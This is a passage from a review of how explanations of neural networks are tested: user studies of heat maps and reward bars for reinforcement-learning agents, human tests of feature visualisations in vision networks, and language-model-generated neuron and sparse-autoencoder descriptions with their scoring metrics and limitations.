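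They then showed 31 students videos of both agents and asked which one had the more robust strategy, then asked again after showing the same videos with heat maps. Before the maps, 11 students chose the agent that had learned the game and 15 chose the one that relied on the hints. With the maps, 18 chose the first agent and 8 chose the second. Five students could not tell either time. About two-thirds also recognised that the second agent was using the hint pixels.

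The planted hints gave the researchers a ground truth, which few heat-map studies have. But every student saw the plain videos first, and no group watched the plain videos twice, so some students may have changed their minds because they had a second look. The gain of seven students is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that the heat maps helped.

Heat maps may have helped in Breakout but failed in Ms. Pac-Man because the tasks differed. The Breakout agent's fault involved a place on the screen, which a heat map can show. The Ms. Pac-Man participants had to identify the agent's goal, which is harder to see in a heat map. An agent that hunts a ghost and one that flees from it may both depend heavily on the ghost, so their maps could look the same. The Breakout students also watched the maps as video, while the participants in the later Ms. Pac-Man study saw still images made with a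 different method.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, ran a larger experiment with proper control groups. Their 124 participants were university students who did not study computer science and had never taken an AI course. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which an agent had to attack one of four quarters of a map. The agent gained points for damage to enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

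The students worked through 14 of the agent's decisions in a two-hour session. For each one, they first predicted what the agent would attack and then saw what it did. What they saw next depended on their group:

- a control group saw no explanation;
- one group saw heat maps;
- one group saw reward bars, which split the score the agent expected from each action into types, such as points for destroying enemy forts;
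- one group saw both heat maps and reward bars.

At the end, the students described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against four basic facts about it. Students who had seen both explanations scored clearly higher than the control group. Anderson and colleagues conclude that both explanations were needed for this improvement. The evidence for that is weaker, because the benefit of a single explanation could easily go undetected in a group of about 30 people. When they compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, the bars made a clear difference. The same comparison for heat maps fell just short of statistical significance.

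Reward bars also helped a few people find a flaw in the agent. It predicted penalties for hurting its friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned to predict these penalties in training, when it sometimes made random moves that hit friends. All eight students who noticed the flaw had seen the reward bars. Only about half of all participants saw them, so this would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

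The results for predictions were different. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. For one decision, 77 per cent of students expected the agent to protect a friend from a nearby tank, but it attacked an enemy elsewhere. In three of the 14 decisions, students who saw both explanations did worst and the control group did best. In one of these three, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. Control students could predict this with a simple rule, while others tried to weigh everything they had seen.

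Anderson and colleagues attribute this to information overload. The pattern could appear in three of 14 decisions by chance, but the timings support their view. At every decision, seeing both explanations added more time than the sum of what each added alone. Students who saw both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had suggested the same cause when people who saw a pricing formula missed its errors.

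The experiment shows that people can get better at describing an agent without getting better at predicting it. This may be partly because the bars were labelled with the agent's expected score, so students who saw them could repeat the label when the researchers asked for a description. Repeating what was on the screen is less useful in a test of simulatability, where people have to predict what the agent will do.

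### Two meanings of "objective"

Researchers who explain reinforcement-learning agents have not agreed on how to test their explanations, as *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observed. They also define "objective" and "subjective" measures differently. That survey and the software toolkit *XRL-Bench* (2024) call a measure objective if a computer can calculate it without people, and subjective if it depends on human feedback of any kind. Gyevnar and Towers call a measure objective if it records what people do with an explanation, and subjective if it records their opinion of it.

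*XRL-Bench* leaves out human tests because they are costly and because people like simple explanations. Nauta and colleagues list the same two objections. The second is a good reason to distrust people's ratings of explanations, but a much weaker reason to avoid asking them questions that have a right answer.

Gyevnar and Towers describe several such questions. Two apply forward and counterfactual simulation to the agent's next action. Two more are about the agent's goal, as in the Ms. Pac-Man study, and its sub-goal, which is what it will try to do over the next few steps.

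Each question rules out some explanations, because an explanation that states the answer makes the test pointless. A sentence about the next action can't be used in a next-action test, but it can be used in a test of goals. Next-action questions are easy to set, but an agent may take thousands of actions, and someone who can predict each one may still miss the overall plan. Goal questions test understanding of the plan, but they require training several agents. For sub-goals, Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish the right answer, so researchers would have to label the situations by hand.

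Towers and colleagues still want researchers to collect ratings. People may refuse to use an explanation they dislike, however well it works, and researchers need to compare ratings with performance to detect overconfidence. The study needed both kinds of data to show that people were often confident when they were wrong.

### Whether lay people should be the judges

The simplest argument for lay participants is that researchers can recruit enough of them. Payments in the Ms. Pac-Man study totaled about £500 for 1,600 answers. By contrast, Siu and colleagues had only 13 people in their most experienced group. A researcher who wants to compare four explanations across four goals would struggle to find enough specialists.

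Lay participants also have nothing to gain from a good result. Towers and colleagues had a stake in two of the four methods they compared, but their participants did not know or care who had invented each one. This removes only one source of bias, because the comparison still depended on the task the researchers chose.

The third argument is that lay participants test whether an explanation works without its author. Researchers who publish a heat map usually add a commentary, which influences how readers interpret the map. Greydanus and colleagues, for instance, found that their agent for the table-tennis game Pong gave the ball little attention while lining up a winning shot and a great deal afterwards. They took this as evidence that the agent had adapted too closely to one opponent. Atrey and colleagues list this among the claims that no experiment supported. A lay participant who sees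 the same map without the commentary may draw a different conclusion or none, and a survey can measure how often that happens.

However, lay people are often not the ones who will use the explanation. Towers and colleagues present their task as a simulation of debugging, but agents are debugged by developers, who already know what a reward is. Forecast rewards were the most technical of the four explanations and got the lowest ratings. Developers might have noticed at once that negative rewards fit only one of the goals. Gyevnar and Towers warn that an explanation designed for a researcher's debugging may be no use to an end user, and the reverse is just as likely.

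The objection is stronger for explanations of a network's internal parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys methods for producing such explanations, which researchers develop to evaluate, predict and control AI models. The output of most of these methods is not meant for the general public, so it is no more damaging if lay people cannot follow it than if they cannot follow a circuit diagram.

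Success by lay participants is therefore easier to interpret than failure. If people with no training can name an agent's goal from a video, developers probably can too. If lay people fail, the explanation may be uninformative, it may require knowledge they lack, or the survey may have described it badly. Some participants told Towers and colleagues that the explanations or the task itself confused them. The survey also had no attention checks after the opening questions, and people who took longer overall tended to be more accurate, so a few may have rushed through for the money.

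Towers and colleagues tested whether participants' backgrounds predicted their accuracy, using a linear regression on age, gender, education, and prior knowledge of AI and of Ms. Pac-Man. Together, these characteristics accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in accuracy (*R*² = 0.221). The researchers interpret this as showing that no characteristic predicted performance.

An *R*² of 0.221 does not show that background has little effect on accuracy. It is equivalent to a correlation of 0.47 between predicted and actual accuracy, which is higher than the 0.325 the researchers report between accuracy and time taken. It does not show that background matters either, because any regression picks up some chance patterns, and more of them as the number of terms grows. With 100 people and five terms, an *R*² this high would be very unlikely by chance. If the researchers split education,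 gender and prior knowledge into categories and had fifteen terms, it could well be luck. They report neither the number of terms nor the effect of each characteristic.

Even a complete regression would only compare lay people with each other. Someone on Prolific who reports knowing a lot about AI may never have trained an agent or had to find out why one failed. To learn whether developers can use these explanations, someone would have to ask developers the same 80 questions. Towers and colleagues have published the agents, the explanation code and the survey answers, so another team could do this without starting from scratch.

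## Pictures that show what a unit in a vision network responds to

The participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study judged a whole agent. Researchers who study the inside of a network often start with a single unit and ask which inputs make it respond. In many vision networks, a unit is a channel, which applies the same pattern of weights at every position in an image. Averaging the results over all positions gives the channel one activation per image.

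### Drawing a picture for one unit

Feature visualisation creates an image that excites one unit as strongly as possible. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, popularised the method with pictures for GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The computer starts from random noise and calculates the gradient, as for a heat map, but then uses it to change the image:

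new image = old image + step size × gradient of the unit's activation.

It repeats this many times, and a researcher infers from the final picture what the unit detects. If the picture fills with fur, for example, she may conclude that the unit detects fur.

Without further constraints, the process produces speckled patterns that strongly activate the unit but don't look like anything recognizable. Researchers therefore blur the image between steps, or shift and rotate it slightly so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes remain. Some also use a second model, trained on real images, to keep the picture realistic, but this makes it harder to tell which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the second model.

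A much simpler approach is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and look at the ones that activate the unit most. Olah and colleagues argued that optimisation has the advantage of separating what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Photographs of dogs usually contain eyes, snouts and fur together, so they may not show which of these the unit responds to.

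They also acknowledged that photographs show more variety, and can show what activates a unit moderately as well as strongly. In one of their examples, a single synthetic picture contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set of synthetic pictures, some without eyes, suggested that it detected fur texture instead. The photographs supported this second explanation, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

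### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could use these pictures to predict a unit's response. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly excited a GoogLeNet unit and nine that produced very low activation. They then chose which of two new photographs also strongly excited the unit, so guessing would be right half the time.

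The references were either synthetic pictures, made with the method of Olah and colleagues, or natural photographs. A third condition had no references. The researchers included the photographs as a simple baseline and did not expect them to work better than the synthetic pictures.

Ten people who knew this type of network took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units. They were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic pictures and 92 per cent with photographs. Without references they were close to 50 per cent. If we assume that people either know the answer or guess, the share they know is

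2 × accuracy − 1,

or 64 per cent with synthetic pictures and 84 per cent with photographs. Participants also answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs, and were more often very confident in their correct answers.

Anyone with a dataset can find photographs that excite a unit, without having to optimise an image or choose constraints, so synthetic pictures are worth making for this purpose only if they work better than photographs. In this study they did worse. If the study had compared them only with having no references, 82 per cent would have looked like a clear success for feature visualisation.

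One objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage, because the images in the question were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is a good answer for someone who wants to predict the network, but it is less convincing for someone who wants to know what causes a unit to respond. A participant who sees nine photographs of dogs can pick the new photograph with a dog in it without knowing which part of the dog the unit responds to.

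A second experiment compared ten experts with 13 lay participants, who were told that the references were a computer program's "favourite images". The researchers had expected experts to do better but found no significant difference (*p* = 0.44). With groups this small, they could have missed a difference of several percentage points. Both groups did better with photographs than with synthetic pictures. In the version with the same number of references as before, accuracy was 91 per cent with photographs and 72 per cent with synthetic pictures, compared with 82 per cent for synthetic pictures in the first experiment. The two experiments used mostly different units, so the 82 per cent should not be taken as a fixed property of the method.

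To check whether the units that researchers choose to publish are unusually clear, Borowski and colleagues also hand-picked nine of the 45 units in their first experiment. People did only slightly better on these units, and they still did better with photographs than with synthetic pictures.

When the researchers reviewed individual questions, they were often surprised that participants had answered correctly, and could not explain how the participants had done it. A high score therefore shows that people can predict a unit's responses in this test, but not that anyone could describe what the unit detects.

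### Covering part of the image

After reviewers and audiences asked about causes, some of the same researchers designed a test of causal understanding. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) started with photographs that strongly excited a unit and made two copies of each. In one copy, a square covered the part whose loss reduced the activation most. In the other, it covered the part whose loss reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more.

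Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. Someone who has identified this will know that covering a dog's head changes the response more than covering its body, but someone who thinks the unit responds to whole dogs may not. If synthetic pictures isolate causes, they should be especially useful for making such predictions.

The researchers recruited 50 people online for each of five conditions: synthetic pictures, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, and no references.

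| References | Choosing between two photographs (Borowski and colleagues, first experiment) | Choosing between two covered copies (Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic pictures | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| Mixed or partly blurred | not tested | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

Every kind of reference was better than none, but synthetic pictures had no clear advantage over the others. Each group's margin of error was around four points, so a modest advantage could have gone undetected.

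People did better than chance even without references, probably because the photographs contain clues. Zimmermann and colleagues tried rules of thumb that use no information about the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was right 63 per cent of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose covered patch had less variation, such as a piece of blue sky. The synthetic pictures added only about four points to this.

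Careless participants are unlikely to explain the low scores. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, and two of the researchers, who knew the task well, scored only 1 to 6 points higher when they took the test. The result depends on the size and shape of the square, which may not fit the feature that matters. People also tended to do better when the two squares differed more in their effect on the unit.

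### Nine networks and 767 units

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. Later networks are larger and classify images more accurately, and there were reasons to hope that their units would be easier to understand. For instance, a network with more units might not have to use one unit for several unrelated things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the two-photograph task to test this hope in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*.

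The study compared nine networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. Some were trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units. About 76,000 of these passed all quality checks, with roughly 30 people judging each unit.

Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to predict. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80 per cent for every network, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs seemed slightly worse. Photographs were also more helpful than synthetic pictures in every network where the researchers compared them, including one trained to resist small, misleading changes to its input. That training produced better synthetic pictures, as earlier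 work had suggested it would, but photographs were still far more helpful.

An accuracy of 80 per cent also overstates how well people understood the units, because the questions used the photographs that activated each unit most and least. The researchers repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs, and fell close to chance when they were synthetic.

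This is a serious limitation, since a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than almost any other. The harder questions might have been unfair if units responded to one thing at the top of their range and to something else just below it. Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign of a separate peak in the activations, so they expect units to respond similarly in both ranges. People seem to have learned from the reference images what activates a unit most strongly, but little about how it responds to other images.

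### A computer takes the test

Testing every unit in GoogLeNet this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. The group therefore published its data so that others could look for a cheaper substitute, and then developed one itself. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) gave the two-photograph task to a computer.

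Their program uses DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each of the two photographs in a question, it calculates

Δ = average similarity to the strongly exciting references − average similarity to the weakly exciting ones.

It then converts the difference between the two photographs into a probability of answering correctly:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α*D*)), where *D* = Δ(right photograph) − Δ(wrong photograph).

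The average of *p* over 20 questions is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score. If the right photograph has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two sets of references, and the wrong one has 0.35 and 0.4, then *D* = 0.3 − (−0.05) = 0.35. The paper sets α to 0.16, but multiplying by 0.16 could not produce a score above about 0.65, and the paper reports scores of 0.99. The researchers probably divided by 0.16, which would give *p* ≈ 0.90 in this example.

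They checked the score against the human answers from the 2023 study. When both were averaged over all the units in each test condition, their correlation was 0.98. For individual units it was 0.80. The human scores vary considerably by chance because each unit had only about 30 answers, and the researchers estimate that even a perfect score would reach a correlation of only about 0.82 for individual units.

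In a more demanding check, the researchers used the scores to predict how well people would do on units that nobody had tested, in GoogLeNet and in another network, ResNet-50. From each network they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. Kohler and colleagues had no such evidence for their measures of how readable a program is.

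Zimmermann and colleagues could then score more than 70 million units from 835 networks. GoogLeNet had the highest average score. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to score lower (correlation about −0.54), although the averages for all the networks were between roughly 0.80 and 0.91. The 2023 study had found no such relationship for photographs, but it compared only nine networks. In a first exploratory test, features from sparse autoencoders did not score systematically higher than the original units.

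The score has the same limitation as the human test, because its questions also use extreme photographs. It was also above chance for a network with random weights, whose units seemed to respond mainly to colour. People may well score above chance on that network too, since a unit that responds to blue is easy to predict. A high score is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything. The score rose steeply in the first round of training and then declined as the network became more accurate, perhaps because complicated detectors replaced simple ones.

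Zimmermann and colleagues hope that engineers will eventually train networks to score well. They would then need to test people again, because a network could learn to raise its DreamSim-based score in ways that no longer help human viewers.

### Newer pictures and newer tests

Researchers have kept working on synthetic pictures despite these results and a warning in *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) that the pictures can be unreliable and misleading. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reuses the covering test with 174 participants to evaluate a newer method, MACO, on three networks. The kind of picture significantly affected accuracy. However, the units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a category the network was trained to recognize. The earlier tests used units from the middle of a network, which have no such label, so the new result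 does not overturn the earlier findings.

*VITAL* (2025) introduces another method and tests it with 58 people. Some tasks asked how well a picture matched a given word or a set of photographs. The paper acknowledges that the word reveals what the picture is supposed to show. In a harder task, participants described the picture themselves. In a separate test, people chose between options, and *VITAL* reports the best results for its own method there too.

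Other recent studies rely on ratings. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models looked at sets of synthetic pictures for 100 sparse-autoencoder features. Without knowing which method had produced each set, they described what its pictures had in common and rated its clarity from 1 to 4. The paper's own method got the highest ratings. Hiding the methods' names removes one source of bias, but raters could agree that a set clearly shows feathers even if the feature responds to something else.

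*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) extends the automatic approach. Its measures include how clearly a unit's example images share a theme and whether they contain several unrelated themes. The researchers ran user studies to check whether these measures agree with human perception.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) again tests people on new images, but asks them to do more than choose between two. It covers features from six networks, including recent general-purpose models such as DINOv3 and SigLIP. In one task, participants click where they expect the feature to appear in a new photograph. A random click will often miss, so luck helps less than in a two-way choice. Recognising that the photograph contains a dog is also not enough if the feature is the dog's ear. Participants see a synthetic picture, photographs and heat maps together,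 so the task can compare how understandable the networks' features are but can't show which kind of picture helped.

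## Descriptions of neurons scored by language models

People can compare pictures at a glance, which made it practical to test hundreds of units in vision networks. To find out what a unit in a language model responds to, they have to read text, and there are too many units to cover this way. GPT-2 XL, which is small by current standards at 1.5 billion parameters, has 307,200 neurons. At five minutes per neuron, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 13 years to describe them all. Researchers have therefore used other language models to write the descriptions and judge them.

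### Writing and scoring a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed the procedure at OpenAI that most later work builds on. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each neuron has an activation at every token. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, describe three steps:

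- **Explain.** The researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and find those that excite the neuron most. GPT-4 reads some of these texts, with the activation beside each token, and writes a short description such as "years".
- **Simulate.** GPT-4 then gets the description and some new texts, without the activations. For each token it predicts how active the neuron will be, from 0 to 10.
- **Score.** A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

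If *a* is the true activation of a token, *p* is the predicted one, and *ā* and *p̄* are their averages over all tokens, then

score = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) ÷ √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²).

Suppose five tokens have true activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 1, 9, 0 and 0. Both sets average 2. The numerator of the formula is 52 and the denominator is √(48 × 62), or about 54.6, so the score is about 0.95. A perfect score is 1, and a score near 0 means that the predictions do not track the true activations.

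In this example, almost all of the score comes from the third token. Without it, the correlation would be −0.33, because GPT-4 predicted some activity at the second token, where there was none, and failed to predict the activity at the fifth. A description can therefore score highly even if it fits little more than the neuron's strongest activations.

### Mostly low scores

*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the published data, gives an average score of about 0.15. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, well under 1 per cent of the total, and considered most of them not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and for larger models.

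A score may be low because the description is poor, or because GPT-4 predicts badly from a good one. The neuron may also respond to several unrelated things, so that no short description fits it. Bills and colleagues found some evidence for this last cause by searching for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe. In one layer, these combinations had an average score of 0.72, compared with 0.15 for single neurons. The scores were high partly because the search adjusted each combination to raise its score, but the result does show that GPT-4 can write and use descriptions when a short one fits the unit.

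The researchers also paid contractors to write descriptions. OpenAI reports that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than the contractors', but those got low scores too. This again suggests that many neurons have no short description. Atkinson and Feucht add that GPT-4 was still worse than people at predicting activations from a description, so better predictions might have raised some of the scores.

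In another check, people compared descriptions of the same neuron and tended to prefer those with higher scores. This gives some reassurance that high-scoring descriptions don't help GPT-4 in a way that no human reader could follow. It is much weaker evidence that the descriptions are true, because people's preferences measure how plausible a description seems.

Bills and colleagues had a more direct test of faithfulness, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL is running:

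ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations ÷ change in output with the neuron's average activation).

If the predicted activations change the model's output probabilities by 0.02 and the average activation changes them by 0.10, the score is 0.8. This test requires a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute.

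### Texts that the score misses

Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as "years", and the neuron fires on only 40 of 200 texts that mention a year. The description is wrong for the other 160, but it could still get an excellent score. The usual scoring set has only ten texts, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. The first five will fit the description. If 1 per cent of all texts mention a year, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does, and so could expose the mistake, is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent.

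Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the explanation of a neuron also depends on the texts used to find its strongest activations. For instance, a neuron that responds to certain numbers might seem to detect years if the texts are history books and prices if they are shopping catalogues. Chen (2026) cites the paper in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*.

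Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, looked for the missing texts. They chose 300 neurons at random from about 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each description, they had another language model, GPT-3.5, list 20 matching words or phrases and put them into sentences. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95 per cent valid, and removed the rest. They also searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens matched the description.

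This gave them two measures:

- **Precision** is the share of texts matching the description on which the neuron fires. The average was 0.64. For the "years" neuron above, it would be 40 ÷ 200, or 0.20.
- **Recall** is the share of texts exciting the neuron that match the description. The average was 0.50.

A neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Descriptions paired with the wrong neurons scored zero on a measure that combines precision and recall, so the real descriptions contained information about their neurons, but they were still wrong about a large share of the texts, even though they came from the best-scoring 0.6 per cent.

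The recall figure may slightly understate the quality of the descriptions, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while Bills and colleagues had claimed only that their best descriptions covered the strongest activations. This objection doesn't apply to precision, since even a faint activation counted as a success, and on average the neuron still failed to activate on 36 per cent of the texts that should have activated it.

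Some errors come from the wording. More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which can be vague. For example, a description about pizza and related food items could cover all Italian food or only what goes on a pizza. Another description, "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to 1995. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, although fewer people could then read the explanations.

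### Swapping a neuron's activation

A description can match when a neuron fires in every text without showing whether the model uses the neuron for anything to do with years. OpenAI acknowledged that its descriptions capture a correlation with the input, not the mechanism behind it.

Huang and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They ran the model on this prompt but replaced the neuron's activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should output 2001. If the output is still 2024, the neuron does not represent the year in a way that affects this task. They ran similar tests for numbers, verb tenses and places, and swapped the activations of groups of neurons as well as single ones.

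Groups of neurons chosen for their high-scoring descriptions changed the output about as often as groups chosen at random, except for number neurons, which did somewhat better. Huang and colleagues found no single neuron whose swap changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

The small effects may be only partly due to GPT-4's descriptions. A language model can spread one concept over hundreds of neurons, so a description could be accurate about a neuron that has almost no effect by itself. But Huang and colleagues also chose groups without descriptions, by measuring which neurons fired on the relevant words and not on others. These groups had much larger effects, so the descriptions were a poor guide to which neurons were influential. An engineer who used the descriptions to choose neurons to edit might do no better than picking at random.

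### Sparse autoencoders and cheaper tests

If single neurons are the wrong units, researchers need others to describe. A sparse autoencoder looks for them by rewriting a layer's activations as a sum:

activations ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern across the layer, called a feature, and *z* is the strength of that feature at the current token. The baseline *b* is the same for every token. Training adjusts the patterns until the sum closely matches the real activations, while allowing only a few strengths to be above zero at once. A layer with 1,000 activations might get 64,000 features, of which 32 are active at any token. Ideally, each feature stands for a single concept, so a short description is more likely to fit it.

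The old procedure is very expensive because there are so many features. In a blog post about its open-source software, the research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 with earlier methods would cost about $200,000. Its own method would cost $1,300 with the language model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The software replaces the prediction of every activation with simpler questions. In **detection**, a language model reads the description and decides which texts contain a token that activates the feature. In **fuzzing**, some tokens are marked, and the model decides whether they fit the description. Both tests are often scored by balanced accuracy:

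balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating texts accepted + share of other texts rejected).

If the judge accepts 18 of 20 activating texts and rejects 3 of 5 others, its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.75. A judge that accepts every text gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions and scores of features, draws the activating texts for its fuzzing test from different parts of the feature's range. This improves on a test that uses only the strongest activations and a few random texts, but the result still depends on the collection of texts. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers had found in chat conversations, which failed to generalise when the same model read ordinary web text.

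A judge can sometimes do well on the simpler tests without the description. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of a small version of GPT-2. The activating texts were 17 tokens long and nearly always had the strongest activation in the middle. Chen found that a rule that accepts a text whenever its ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.98, compared with 0.84 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

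The 0.98 is somewhat uncertain because Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, and Chen had to rebuild them from the program's code. If the marks on the non-activating texts were placed randomly, the rule's accuracy would be 0.88, and its lead over the language models could be due to chance. Non-activating texts had 3.6 marks on average and activating texts had 1.9, although Neuronpedia describes the proportions as equal. A rule that only counts the marks, and so does not depend on where they are, had an accuracy of 0.97.

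There is little sign that the language models used the position of the marks. In the few cases where the middle token pointed to the wrong answer, they usually answered correctly anyway. Chen could not determine whether the number of marks helped the models. The rules show that 0.84 is not an impressive score on these texts, though they don't show that the descriptions are bad.

Chen recommends giving the judge a description that belongs to another feature, much like a placebo explanation. On new texts cut at random positions, an open version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters predicted activations with an average correlation of 0.19 when given the right description and 0.02 when given the wrong one. The descriptions therefore helped the model predict activations, although a correlation of 0.19 is still low.

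### Similar scores from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomisation test used for heat maps to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each autoencoder and took the fuzzing test.

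Trained and random networks often had about the same scores, particularly for the larger models. In the smallest models, random networks scored lower. Earlier work on single-layer language models had also found a clear difference between trained and random networks.

A third kind of network, used as a control, kept its trained weights but received each token as fresh random numbers, so the same word was represented differently each time it appeared. Its scores were close to chance. The test can therefore detect when there is nothing to describe, and a network with random weights must still contain something that people can describe.

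The high scores for random networks probably come from the text itself. Even a network with random weights starts by turning the same word into the same numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires whenever "Thursday" appears. "The word Thursday" correctly describes that feature, so its high score is justified. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks either preserve the structure of the text or add to it, but they don't settle which.

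To find out whether the features differed in kind, they measured how widely each one spread its activation over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ *q* log₂ *q*,

where *q* is the share of the feature's activation that falls on a given token. A feature that fires only on "Thursday" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four different tokens has an entropy of 2. In trained networks, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as it should if later features stand for more abstract things. In random networks it stayed low, which means that most features responded to one token or a few.

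The result shows that a high average score is not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found what the network learned, though people commonly infer this. The descriptions may still be true, since even a random network can be described accurately. Autoencoders may also still find learned features in trained networks. Heap and colleagues say that some features of trained models clearly come from learning, and their entropy measure shows a difference that the fuzzing score does not. They recommend routinely comparing results against random networks and measuring how abstract the features are.

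A comparison with simple word statistics can partly answer the same question. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) explain how the language model gpt-oss-20b routes each token to particular sub-networks. Descriptions based on autoencoder features scored 0.49, while descriptions based only on which tokens went to which sub-network scored 0.30. The features therefore added information beyond the token's identity.

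Researchers can also test a method on units whose correct description they already know. Atkinson and Feucht discuss a method called Summarize and Score, which recovered 88 per cent of the known descriptions of artificial units. With added noise or a narrower collection of texts, it recovered about 67 per cent. They point out that the texts came from the same dataset as the descriptions, which may have made the task too easy.

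### Model judges compared with human judges

In all of these tests, a program can score the judge's answers because the true activations are known. Many papers now also use language models to make more subjective judgments, such as whether an explanation is complete or trustworthy. These judgments can't be checked against activations, so researchers compare the model's ratings with people's. Few of these comparisons involve explanations of a network's internals, but they give some idea of when model judges can be trusted.

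*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) does concern the inside of a network. It evaluates AI agents that explain circuits, which are groups of connected units that carry out a task together. The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two judges agree on 90 per cent of cases and would agree on 60 per cent by chance, κ is 0.75. Between people and model judges, κ was 0.75 for the quality of the agents' descriptions and 0.86 for task accuracy. It was only 0.48 for whether an agent had a sound plan for validating its explanation, and the human annotators also agreed less with each other on that question. The paper therefore uses model judges for the first two measures but advises against relying on them for the third.

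*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a study of explanations for software failures, found a similar pattern. Twelve people and three language models assessed 24 explanations. The people and the models largely agreed on whether an explanation identified the cause and helped with a repair, but the models passed about 90 per cent of the explanations for brevity, while the people passed 58 per cent.

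Agreement between model judges and people was much worse on trust. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) looks at explanations that language models give of their own answers. Two of its model judges, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, rated trustworthiness very similarly, with a correlation of 0.86. But no judge's ratings had a statistically significant correlation with those from the user study. Comparing only the two models with each other would have made their ratings seem reliable.

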